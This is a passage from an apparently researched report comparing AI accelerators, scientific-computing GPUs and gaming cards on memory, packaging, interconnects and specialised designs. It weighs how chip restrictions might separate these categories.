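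Dally's factor for manufacturing is much smaller than the 8 in the table because he measured performance per watt. Manufacturers can now fit far more transistors on a die, but the energy each one uses has not fallen nearly as fast. Chips therefore draw more power, up to 300 watts for the V100 and up to 1,400 for the B300.

Estimates of future growth depend heavily on the gains from shorter number formats, which are the least repeatable. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers removed twelve bits, and only another one or two can still be removed. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares FP16 on older chips with FP4 on newer ones. They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They find that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years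 between 2007 and 2025.

Games and simulations benefited much less from the increase. From the V100 to Rubin, the number of transistors rose by a factor of 16 and the dense FP16 matrix rate by a factor of 32, but the FP32 vector rate, which matters to both games and simulations, rose only by a factor of 8.

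## Memory, packaging and links between chips

Rubin's matrix units can perform 35,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, but its memory can deliver only about 39 trillion FP4 numbers in that time. Each number has to be used in about 900 operations to keep the matrix units busy. The figure for the V100, in FP16, was about 280. Memory has fallen behind because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues find, the size and bandwidth of memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Manufacturers have responded by moving memory closer to the processor and building faster links between processors. Both changes help simulation as well as AI.

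### HBM and GDDR

The bandwidth of a memory system depends on how many data wires it has and how fast each one runs:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = number of wires × gigabits per second on each wire ÷ 8

Graphics memory (GDDR) sends data very fast over a small number of wires. Manufacturers solder separate memory chips to the circuit board around the processor. Wiring on a circuit board is coarse, so even the largest gaming cards have room for only about 512 data wires.

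High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has many more wires and runs each one more slowly. The manufacturer stacks several memory dies and connects them with vertical wires that pass through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. A stack of HBM4, the newest version, has 2,048 data wires, and Rubin has eight stacks. According to Nvidia, each stack is 12 dies high and the total capacity is 288 GB, which works out at 3 GB per die.

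| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Data wires | Gigabits per second per wire | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | GDDR7 | 32 GB | 512 | 28 | 1.8 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | HBM3 | 80 GB | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 TB/s |
| B300 (2025) | HBM3e | 288 GB | 8,192 | 7.8 | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | HBM4 | 288 GB | 16,384 | 10.7 | 22 TB/s |

Rubin has 12 times the memory bandwidth of the RTX 5090 gaming card and nine times the capacity. The gap is much smaller for older data-centre chips, and the RTX 5090's GDDR7 is slightly faster than the HBM2 on the first A100 of 2020, which reached about 1.6 TB/s. A rule against HBM would therefore cover different chips from a rule against high bandwidth.

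Games can use HBM, and AMD sold several gaming cards with it between 2015 and 2019 before returning to GDDR. The obstacle is cost. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* estimates that GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte. Games also run well with less bandwidth. At 60 frames a second, the RTX 5090 can move 30 GB per frame, or about 3,600 bytes for each of the 8.3 million pixels on a 4K screen.

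HBM has also become scarce. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported that the shortage led Nvidia to test versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with much less memory. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, described a move from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of eight. If the dies themselves stayed the same, this would cut capacity by a third, but bandwidth could stay the same because a shorter stack has as many data wires.

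### Joining several dies in one package

Advanced packaging, the technology that puts HBM beside a processor, also lets manufacturers build one processor from several dies. The machines that print chips can expose only about 8 square centimetres at a time, and Nvidia's largest dies are close to that limit. Blackwell and Rubin therefore use two dies each. Earlier Nvidia boards with two GPU dies, such as the K80, connected them through a fairly slow switch. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the newer chips use a custom connection instead. Software can treat the pair as one GPU.

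A GPU with four dies seems to have been too ambitious for now. Nvidia planned one, Rubin Ultra, but *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) cites a report that the company dropped the plan over manufacturing concerns.

### How memory limits text generation

To generate a token, a processor has to read every active weight, meaning every weight the model uses for that token. For a single user, this sets an upper limit on speed:

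tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model has 32 billion weights, all active, stored in NVFP4 at 4.5 bits each. They take up 18 GB, which fits on all four chips in the table. The limit is about 100 tokens per second on the RTX 5090, 186 on the H100, 444 on the B300 and 1,222 on Rubin. (The H100 has no FP4 matrix arithmetic, but it can store 4-bit weights and convert them as they arrive.)

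At 1,222 tokens per second, Rubin performs only 78 TFLOPS, or 0.2% of its dense FP4 peak. Developers can exceed this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens.

Many large models divide their layers into groups of weights called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck told reporters that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has more than 200 experts per layer and activates eight (Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026). The model has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. If the weights were stored in NVFP4, the processor would read only 18 GB per token, but the whole model would take up about 560 GB and need at least two Rubin GPUs or 18 RTX 5090s to hold it.

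Long conversations add more data to read. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache and rereads them to generate each new one. If the 32-billion-weight model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each layer, 400,000 tokens of context take up 52 GB. Rubin must then read 70 GB per token, which lowers its maximum speed from 1,222 to about 310 tokens per second.

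Serving several users at once helps less in this case, because they can share the weights but each needs a separate cache. Five such users would fill almost all of Rubin's 288 GB of memory and get at most about 390 tokens per second in total, only a quarter more than one user would get alone.

### Simulation needs the same memory

The first section's FP64 stencil takes 4.7 billion operations and moves 9.5 GB to update one quantity across a grid of 840 × 840 × 840 boxes, the size that Agdestein and Sanderse fitted on an H100. The table gives the shortest possible time for each part of the job, using native FP64 vector rates of about 1.6, 34, 1.3 and 33 TFLOPS.

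| Chip | Moving the data | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 5.3 ms | 2.9 ms |
| H100 | 2.8 ms | 0.14 ms |
| B300 | 1.2 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Rubin | 0.43 ms | 0.14 ms |

Memory limits the speed of every chip except the B300. Even the gaming card, whose FP64 arithmetic is almost as slow as the B300's, spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

Sparse matrices need even more data for each operation. A program usually stores each non-zero entry as an 8-byte value and a 4-byte position, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. At 22 TB/s, Rubin can therefore reach at most 3.7 TFLOPS, about a ninth of its FP64 vector peak. This calculation closely resembles text generation for a single user, since both multiply a matrix by one column of numbers and use each matrix entry once.

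The values that simulations need are also often scattered through memory. Nvidia says GPU cores often sit idle in such work while they wait for data, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026). Nvidia plans a GPU called Rubin HPC for 2028 that should speed up stencils and sparse matrices. It will have more than 50,000 vector lanes, compared with Rubin's 28,672. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports that it will have eight sites for HBM. Nvidia has not yet published the chip's memory bandwidth.

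HBM thus distinguishes AI and simulation chips from gaming cards fairly well, but it is a poor way to tell AI chips from simulation chips.

### Links between chips

When a model is too large or too slow on one GPU, developers spread it over several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and multiplies the same inputs by its slice. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results before the next stage can start. A transformer usually needs two of these exchanges per layer when it processes data, and more when it calculates how to change the weights.

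A scale-up link, a very fast direct connection between accelerators, keeps these exchanges short. The sixth generation of Nvidia's version, NVLink, gives each Rubin GPU 3.6 TB/s, counting both directions. That is 14 times as fast as PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, which reaches 256 GB/s on the same basis, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*.

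As a rough example from training, suppose eight Rubin GPUs share a layer with 800 million weights and process 8,192 tokens at once, each represented by 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers. The multiplications take about 0.4 milliseconds at the GPUs' peak speed for dense FP16 matrix operations. Every GPU sends and receives about 235 MB in each exchange, so two exchanges take 0.26 milliseconds over NVLink and 3.7 milliseconds over PCIe. With PCIe, the GPUs would be waiting about 90% of the time, unless the program could overlap the exchanges with other work.

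Another reason models with experts need fast links is that the experts a token needs may be on different GPUs, so the GPUs constantly send tokens to one another. Training also requires GPUs that worked on different data to combine their proposed changes to the weights. They do this only once per training step, so developers can often use a slower network for it.

Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink switches, using more than 5,000 copper cables. Copper is cheap and needs little power, but it works only over short distances at NVLink's speeds. Buck said that a main reason for liquid cooling was to pack the GPUs closely enough to use copper. Nvidia has also built a prototype that connects 576 GPUs, although Buck conceded in March 2026 that the models of the time did not benefit from connecting more than 72.

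In Google's larger TPU training systems, each chip instead has direct links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are connected. Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, has 1.2 TB/s of link bandwidth per chip, a third of Rubin's, but one system can connect 9,216 chips. During training, the links carry the same kinds of data as NVLink. IBM used a similar grid in its Blue Gene supercomputers, because a simulation divided into blocks of space mostly exchanges data between neighbouring blocks.

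Gaming cards don't need such links because nearly all games run on one GPU. Nvidia used to let players combine cards, but splitting a picture or alternating frames between them took extra work from game developers and could make motion uneven. The RTX 3090 of 2020 still had a much slower version of NVLink, but Nvidia left it out of the RTX 4090 in 2022. This freed chip area for other circuits, and probably also protected sales of data-centre GPUs, since linked gaming cards would have been a cheap alternative for AI.

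For some calculations, supercomputers need fast links at least as much as AI systems do, but stencil calculations may not need them. If each GPU holds a block of 840 × 840 × 840 boxes, the GPUs only have to exchange the values on the block's six faces. These come to 34 MB for each quantity, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds to send over NVLink and 0.26 over PCIe. Rubin needs 0.43 milliseconds to update the block, so even PCIe might be adequate.

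A Fourier transform is much harder, because each GPU has to send nearly all of its data to the others. For the same block, that is 4.7 GB, which takes 2.6 milliseconds over NVLink and 37 over PCIe. Even NVLink is slower than the memory here. A simulation that uses Fourier transforms to find the pressure may have to repeat the exchange several times per step.

Scientific centres therefore buy the same linked systems as AI companies. Nvidia lists Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, which is building the Blue Lion supercomputer, as a customer for Vera Rubin, its platform combining Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs. Rubin HPC will also have NVLink, in its seventh generation.

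### AI chips without HBM

A language model handles a request in two stages that need very different hardware. First it processes the whole prompt at once, which engineers call prefill. Each weight it reads from memory can be used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Then it generates the answer token by token, and memory is the bottleneck. A chip that handles only one of these stages may not need HBM.

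Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, which it designed for prefill, in September 2025. The chip had 128 GB of GDDR7 and a single die in a conventional package, without the advanced packaging that HBM requires. SemiAnalysis estimated its memory bandwidth at 2 TB/s, based on 512 wires each carrying 32 gigabits per second. *Rubin CPX*, a reference page on the chip, gives its speed as 30,000 TFLOPS in NVFP4, which it assumes is a sparse rate.

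Those figures suit prefill well for the 32-billion-weight model, because the CPX could read the weights in 9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a 100,000-token prompt would take at least 210 milliseconds. The chip could generate at most about 110 tokens per second for one user, less than a tenth of Rubin's limit.

Nvidia never shipped this version. At its GTC conference in March 2026, Buck said Nvidia had pulled the CPX to focus on faster token generation, but called it "still a good idea" for a later generation. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of* cites a Korean report that nobody had ordered circuit boards or memory for it. There may also have been a technical reason, as industry sources told Digital Today that GDDR7 lacked the bandwidth and capacity for prefill in practice. The simple calculation above leaves out the KV cache, which grows with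 the prompt and also has to fit in memory.

Reports since then conflict. Around the start of September 2026, 李 reported in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* that, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, Nvidia had restarted the project with NVLink at 1 to 1.5 TB/s and 168 GB of HBM4 instead of GDDR7, and would begin production in early 2027. In November, however, HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site, wrote that Nvidia had confirmed it had cancelled the CPX, though the site may have meant only the original design. Either way, the GDDR7 version appears to have been dropped, and if Kuo is right, its successor will be much more like an ordinary data-centre GPU.

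For token generation, Nvidia turned to a chip with no HBM or GDDR. The Groq 3 LPU, based on technology that Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq, keeps its data in SRAM, a fast type of memory built into the processor. Buck put its bandwidth at seven times that of HBM, which would be about 150 TB/s. But SRAM normally uses six transistors for each bit, while the memory in HBM and GDDR uses one transistor and a capacitor. An LPU therefore holds only 500 MB, and a rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 GB in total, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU.

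The first version works in FP8, so a model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 LPUs for the weights alone. Nvidia's solution is to split each layer between LPUs and Rubin GPUs. The LPUs store the experts' weights and do the multiplications that use them, then send the results to the GPUs, which keep the KV cache in HBM and do the rest. Buck said that two LPU racks and one Rubin rack could match dozens of LPU racks working alone. The two LPU racks hold only 256 GB, so he must have meant a smaller model or part of a large one.

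CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) reports that Nvidia planned to sell the LPU racks from the second half of 2026. Buck expects them to be used for the most demanding applications, such as AI agents that exchange text at about 1,000 tokens per second, and ordinary chatbots to keep running on GPUs alone. A restriction on HBM would not cover the LPU, but it would still cover the Rubin GPUs that make large models affordable to run on the LPU.

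## Chips built only for AI

The Groq LPU is one of several accelerators that depart from the GPU's design. A GPU has to run programs that its makers cannot foresee, so it has a lot of general-purpose hardware. It keeps thousands of threads ready and switches to another group whenever one is waiting for memory. Its caches store recently used data in case the program needs it again.

Most neural networks are much more predictable, because their matrices have fixed sizes and the same layers run in the same order for every input. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, can therefore plan most of the run in advance, including when each block of data should arrive. This lets designers of AI-only chips replace most caches with plain on-chip memory that software fills, and much of the hardware scheduling with the compiler's plan. They also leave out rendering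 hardware and FP64 circuits, and use the space for matrix units and memory.

### Google's TPUs

Google's first TPU could only run trained models, in 8-bit integers. The second, in 2017, could also train them, because Google added BF16 arithmetic, HBM, a vector unit and links between chips. Matrix multiplications still run through a systolic array. The compiler schedules when weights and inputs are copied from HBM into on-chip memory, and the vector unit handles steps such as softmax.

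Google then roughly alternated between chips for training and chips for inference (running finished models), according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In April 2026 it announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. It has since added two systems to that generation, the 8i Max for very long contexts and the 8tx for confidential inference, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The TPU figures below come from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026).

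| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Training | Inference | Both |
| Dense FP4 matrix peak (TFLOPS) | 12,600 | 10,100 | 35,000 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| FP4 operations per byte of bandwidth | 1,930 | 1,170 | 1,590 |
| Chips in one scale-up system | 9,600 | Up to 1,152 | 72 |

The inference chip has less arithmetic capacity and more memory bandwidth than the training chip, which fits the finding that memory usually limits token generation. It also has three times as much on-chip memory (384 MB), so more of the KV cache can stay close to the arithmetic units.

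The two chips also connect to other chips differently. The 8t uses Google's usual three-dimensional grid, with opposite edges joined so that each line of chips forms a ring. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway round each ring, so a message needs up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This matters little in much of training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. But in a mixture-of-experts model, a token's data may have to go to any chip. The 8i therefore uses a network with more long-distance links, which cuts the maximum to seven hops.

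Google has had to add some hardware for work that is less regular than matrix multiplication. The 8t's SparseCore circuit fetches scattered rows from large tables, which might hold a list of numbers for each word or product. The 8i has a circuit that adds up partial results from different cores. Gupta and Mugazambi say it cuts the on-chip delay of such exchanges fivefold.

Broadcom helps Google make its TPUs, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the 8i matched or even beat Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The specifications don't support this for individual chips, since Rubin has 3.5 times the 8i's FP4 rate and 2.6 times its memory bandwidth. The claim may hold for cost or for whole systems.

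### Trainium and Ascend

Amazon's Trainium closely resembles the TPU. Each core has a systolic array of 128 × 128 cells, separate engines for vector and single-number arithmetic, and a few small programmable processors for operations that the designers didn't foresee. A matrix multiplication runs as it does on a TPU, and the sums accumulate in a small separate memory, from which the vector engine reads them. Amazon uses one design for both training and inference, as NAND Research notes of Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025.

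Huawei's Ascend chips process matrices in blocks instead of as a stream. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a core with a "Cube" unit for matrices and, in recent versions, two vector units. A transfer engine copies tiles of the two matrices into small buffers next to the Cube unit. The Cube unit multiplies them, keeps the running total in another buffer, and writes it out when the block is finished. The programmer or compiler has to specify nearly every one of these copies. If they are poorly planned, the Cube unit sits idle, whereas a GPU's caches would partly compensate.

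The 910A, an early version, shows how narrow such a chip can be. Its matrix units reach 256 TFLOPS in dense FP16, but FP32 arithmetic has to run on the vector units, at 2 TFLOPS. Huawei made its later chips less specialised. The 910B can multiply matrices directly in FP32 at 73.7 TFLOPS, and each of the two dies in the 910C reaches 94.7. A whole 910C therefore reaches 189.4 TFLOPS in FP32 matrix products, more than Rubin's vector units, which peak at 130. None of these Huawei chips has FP64 circuits.

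### Cerebras and Groq

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of dies, but Cerebras makes a single chip from almost the whole wafer. Its 2024 chip, the WSE-3, is about 21 centimetres across and has 900,000 small cores, with 44 GB of SRAM spread among them. Each core has a small arithmetic unit for FP16 and FP32 and direct connections to its four neighbours. The chip has no HBM, no memory that all the cores share and no large matrix unit.

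For training, the cores hold the inputs to a layer, and a separate memory system sends in the weights. When a weight arrives, a core multiplies it by the inputs it holds and adds the result to a running total. The wafer can skip weights of zero because the memory system doesn't need to send them. For fast inference, the weights stay in SRAM. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights would need at least 46 wafers.

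Groq went furthest in giving the compiler control. Its chips have no caches and no circuits that decide at run time which instruction goes next. The compiler fixes the clock cycle in which each number leaves memory, crosses the chip and reaches the weights stored in a matrix unit. Because this timing is known in advance, many chips can work in step without pausing to synchronize. But the design is poorly suited to programs whose sequence of instructions depends on their data.

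Both designs have found large customers. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Cerebras runs models for OpenAI and that Nvidia absorbed most of Groq in a $20 billion deal.

### Chips for one kind of model, or one model

Some start-ups also restrict which models their chips can run. In 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Its designers could leave out the hardware that other kinds of network need and fit more multipliers, but buyers would be betting that transformers remain dominant.

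Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip. Its HC1, from 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, according to the company. Memory usually limits this speed. In NVFP4 the model takes up 4.5 GB, so Rubin's HBM could deliver the weights at most 4,900 times a second. The HC1 never has to fetch them, because each weight sits beside the circuit that uses it. But the owner can make only small adjustments to the model, and running a different model requires a new chip.

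### Their share of AI computing

AI-only chips provide a substantial share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's share. Google's TPUs would then account for about 19% of the world's total. Adding Amazon's and Huawei's chips probably brings the AI-only share to between a quarter and a third, although this is a rough guess.

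The figures depend on how one counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on its peak rate for dense 8-bit operations. Counting in the 4-bit format FP4 would favour Nvidia, because the B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while TPUs before the 2026 generation had no FP4 mode. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and those for Trainium are the least certain. The count also leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras.

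The share may be rising. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* cites a projection that custom chips would account for 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026. That figure counts servers, so it is a poor measure of computing power, but it is in the same range.

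### Scientific work on Ascend

*Ascend to Science* is the broadest recent test of whether a chip built only for AI can do other work. For the paper, researchers at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen adapted five scientific programs to Ascend chips.

| Program | Precision | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large system of linear equations | FP16 on the Ascend, FP64 on CPUs | No other make of chip | Speed grew almost in line with the number of chips |
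| Main patterns in a large matrix (low-rank SVD) | FP32 | Nvidia H800 | About 10 times as fast, probably with a different algorithm |
| FP32 matrix product on a 910A | Rebuilt from FP16 | Native FP32 on a 910B | About 60 TFLOPS, against 65 falling to 45 on large matrices |
| Simulation of a 30-qubit quantum circuit | Probably FP32 | Nvidia A800 | 11.4 seconds, against 14.3 |
| Atoms changing places in an alloy | FP32 and 16-bit integers | Nvidia H800 | Half as fast per chip |

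The matrix product shows how software can make up for missing hardware. The program splits each FP32 number into a large FP16 part and a small FP16 remainder, so that A = A₁ + A₂ and B = B₁ + B₂. The full product has four terms, but A₂B₂ is so small that the program can leave it out:

A × B ≈ A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

The 910A does three FP16 multiplications for each FP32 one, which limits it to a third of its FP16 peak of 256 TFLOPS, or about 85 TFLOPS. In a separate paper on this method, Xue and colleagues report reaching 65.3 TFLOPS, more than 30 times the peak of the chip's vector units. Two FP16 significands together hold 22 bits, slightly fewer than FP32's 24. The method also fails for numbers too large or too small for FP16, so it can't replace FP32 everywhere.

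The alloy program is the best example of the work involved. It repeatedly proposes that two neighbouring atoms swap places, calculates the change in energy, and accepts or rejects the swap. On a GPU, each thread can fetch the atoms it needs and then take one branch or the other. The Ascend's vector units handle both steps poorly, so the researchers kept two copies of the atoms so that data could be read in contiguous blocks, replaced each branch with code that calculates both outcomes and uses a mask to pick one, and scheduled every transfer by hand.

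The first, direct version of the energy calculation took 83.4 seconds. The final version took 0.015 seconds, which was more than 5,500 times faster, while an A800 took 0.0105 seconds. A laboratory that ported its code without reworking it would have concluded that the chip was useless.

The tenfold lead in the matrix-pattern test deserves little weight, because the paper describes the GPU's program as a randomised method in one place and as a full decomposition in another. If the GPU was finding all the patterns while the Ascend found only the strongest tenth, the test is a poor comparison of the chips. The quantum result is more convincing, because the GPU ran Nvidia's own optimised library and has more memory bandwidth. The Ascend program did well by applying several steps of the circuit to each block of data before sending it back to memory.

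All five programs also had expert help, and the researchers thank the team behind the Ascend programming tools for its sustained collaboration. More importantly, they did not test sparse matrices, Fourier transforms or general stencils, which make up much of ordinary simulation. They expect the hardware to handle sparse matrices poorly. They also had to run work that needed true FP64 on a CPU.

### Scientific work on TPUs

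Physicists use the Ising model to study magnets. It is a grid of points that each hold +1 or −1 and tend to match their neighbours. To update the grid, a program has to add up the values of each point's neighbours. *High Performance Monte Carlo Simulation of Ising Model on TPU Clusters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) turns this step into a matrix product, so a matrix unit can do it even though the step looks poorly suited to one.

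They multiplied the grid by a matrix with ones just above and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a row of four points, (1, −1, 1, 1), this gives (−1, 2, 0, 1), where each entry is the sum of the points to its left and right. A second product adds the neighbours above and below. In a block 128 points wide, at most two of the 128 multiplications behind each result contribute to it, but the matrix unit is fast enough that this doesn't matter much.

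In a simulation of the 2D Ising model using BF16, one core of a third-generation TPU updated about 13 billion grid points per second, roughly 10% more than an Nvidia V100 in the best GPU results the TPU researchers knew of. The low precision did not harm the results, since each point is only +1 or −1 and chance decides the updates. *High Performance Implementations of the 2D Ising Model on GPUs* (Romero, Bisson and colleagues, 2020) found that even a basic GPU program could beat the published TPU speeds. Most of that paper's team worked for Nvidia, but the result still suggests that the TPU had been compared with weak GPU software.

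Dense linear algebra suits TPUs much better. *Large-scale distributed linear algebra with tensor processing units* (Lewis, Beall and colleagues, 2022) describes using 1,024 third-generation chips to multiply two FP32 matrices, each with more than a million rows and columns, in about two minutes. That takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the system ran at about 19,000 TFLOPS, or 19 TFLOPS per chip, compared with the V100's FP32 vector peak of 15.7 TFLOPS.

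TPUs multiply FP32 numbers by splitting each one into three BF16 pieces, because three 8-bit significands together cover the 24 bits of an FP32 significand. Of the nine products between pieces, the chip computes the six that matter most. Researchers had to rearrange other tasks, such as solving linear equations, so that they consisted mainly of large matrix products.

Pederson, Kozlowski and colleagues (2023) built on this work in *Large-scale quantum chemistry with tensor processing units*, which calculated the electronic structure of a cluster of 10,327 water molecules, the largest calculation of its type at the time. They worked mostly in FP32 and used slower, emulated FP64 towards the end. They could therefore solve a problem that needed some double precision without FP64 circuits, but they had to decide where lower precision was enough.

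### Molecular dynamics on a wafer

In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System*, Santos, Moore and colleagues (2024) simulated the movement of about 800,000 metal atoms on Cerebras's WSE-2, the predecessor of the WSE-3. They gave every atom its own core. At each step, each core shared its atom's position with the cores around it, calculated the forces on the atom and updated its position.

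The wafer computed more than 270,000 steps per second in FP32, 179 times as many as Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer in the public rankings. Frontier could still simulate far more atoms at once. But when a problem this small is split across thousands of GPUs, they spend most of their time exchanging data. The wafer avoids this delay because neighbouring atoms sit on neighbouring cores.

The researchers had to write the program from scratch around this layout. The method suits forces that act over short distances, and the number of cores limits how many atoms it can simulate.

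Cerebras' chips can also run stencils well. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) reports solving a system of equations on a grid of 548 million points at 860 TFLOPS, about a third of the first wafer's peak. GPUs usually reach a much smaller fraction of their peak on such problems because memory can't supply data fast enough. However, the solver mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which would be too imprecise for many simulations.

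These successes probably don't carry over to TPUs or Ascend chips. The wafer does well because it has hundreds of thousands of small, fairly general cores with memory right beside them. Cerebras chose that design for AI, but it also suits simulations that divide space into small pieces.

### Restricting AI-only chips

The experiments suggest that specialisation usually makes other work difficult rather than impossible. A rule against AI-only chips would therefore restrict some non-AI work, but very little. Gamers would lose nothing, because these chips have no rendering hardware and game makers don't write software for them. Most laboratories would lose nothing either, since a GPU runs their existing programs without months of rewriting. The few groups that have already rewritten their programs for AI-only chips would lose out, and those simulating atoms on a wafer-scale chip might find no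 good substitute.

This makes AI-only chips the clearest example of chips that could be restricted separately. But if they provide between a quarter and a third of AI computing power, a rule that covered only them would miss most of it, and buyers could switch to GPUs.

AI developers already switch between GPUs and TPUs fairly easily, because they mostly write their programs in frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, which run on both, though tuning them for speed still takes work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Nvidia GPUs and large numbers of TPUs and Trainium chips. OpenAI, long dependent on Nvidia, said in October 2026 that it planned to buy TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A ban on TPUs could send such customers back to Nvidia, as long as Nvidia had enough GPUs to sell.

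## How far gaming chips and AI chips have separated

To extend a restriction from AI-only chips to GPUs, a government would have to distinguish AI GPUs from gaming GPUs. In 2017 matrix units would have been an almost perfect test, because Nvidia's V100 had them and ordinary gaming cards did not. The V100's chip could still render games, though, and Nvidia sold it on a card with display outputs, the Titan V. Gaming cards have since gained matrix units, so the better test now is rendering hardware, nearly all of which has been removed from top data-centre GPUs.

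### Rendering hardware in data-centre GPUs

The A100 of 2020 has no display connectors, ray-tracing cores or video encoder, according to Nvidia (2020). But it has 432 texture units, more than the 328 on the RTX 3090, the top gaming card of the same generation. Scientific programs can also use these units to look up and interpolate data.

Nvidia went further with the H100. Its multiprocessors come in 66 pairs, and Nvidia (2022) says only two pairs, or 3%, can run the programs that position triangles and colour pixels. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the H100 as having 24 of the circuits that write finished pixels to memory, compared with 176 on Nvidia's current top gaming card, the RTX 5090. When reviewers ran an H100 through a standard games benchmark in 2023, it scored about as well as the graphics built into a laptop processor.

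Nvidia lists vector lanes, matrix units and on-chip memory in each of the B300's multiprocessors, but no ray-tracing cores. It does not say how many of the multiprocessors can still render graphics. The chip has decoders for video and JPEG images because AI developers often train models on large collections of pictures.

Some data-centre GPUs can still render graphics well. Nvidia puts its gaming chips on server cards, such as the L40S, for customers who want to run AI models, stream games or render films.

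AMD separated its gaming and data-centre GPUs more completely. They shared one architecture until 2019, when AMD began to split them into RDNA for games and CDNA for its Instinct data-centre GPUs. The first CDNA product, the MI100 of 2020, had no rasteriser, no circuits for blending pixels and no display engine, though it could still decode video.

AMD now wants to reunite its gaming and data-centre architectures. In September 2024 Jack Huynh, who ran its graphics business, said a single architecture called UDNA would replace both. The main reason was software. A program written for a Radeon gaming card may not run well on an Instinct GPU, whereas Nvidia's CUDA covers both kinds of chip. Huynh gave no firm date. In January 2026 AMD was still using the CDNA name for the Instinct MI500, planned for 2027, so the merger seems to be some way off for data-centre chips.

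A shared architecture would not require a shared chip. AMD could use the same instructions and similar matrix units in both lines and still leave the rasteriser out of Instinct. Nvidia already does something like this. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* suggested at the H100's launch that Nvidia was moving to separate designs for computing and graphics. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has one name and the same generation of tensor cores for both lines, but the chips are quite different.

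### How games use matrix units

Nvidia put matrix units in its gaming cards in 2018 with the RTX 20 series. Intel followed in 2022. AMD added matrix instructions the same year and FP8 support in 2025. Games use these features mainly to generate pixels that the GPU would otherwise have to render.

**Upscaling** produces a sharp picture from a smaller one. Nvidia's version is part of a set of techniques called DLSS. For a 4K screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a game can render each frame at 1,920 by 1,080, a quarter as many pixels. It moves the camera by a fraction of a pixel each time, so that successive frames capture slightly different details. The game gives a neural network the new frame, the depth of each pixel and motion vectors, which record how far each part of the picture has moved. The software uses these vectors to line up the previous output with the new frame, and the network calculates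 how much of each to use at every point. This is hard where an object has just come into view, because the previous output has nothing useful there.

The network runs on the matrix units. Until 2025 it was a convolutional network, which combines nearby pixels. Nvidia then switched to a transformer, which has twice as many parameters and can find patterns across a wider area. A related network cleans up noise in ray-traced pictures, so the game can trace fewer rays.

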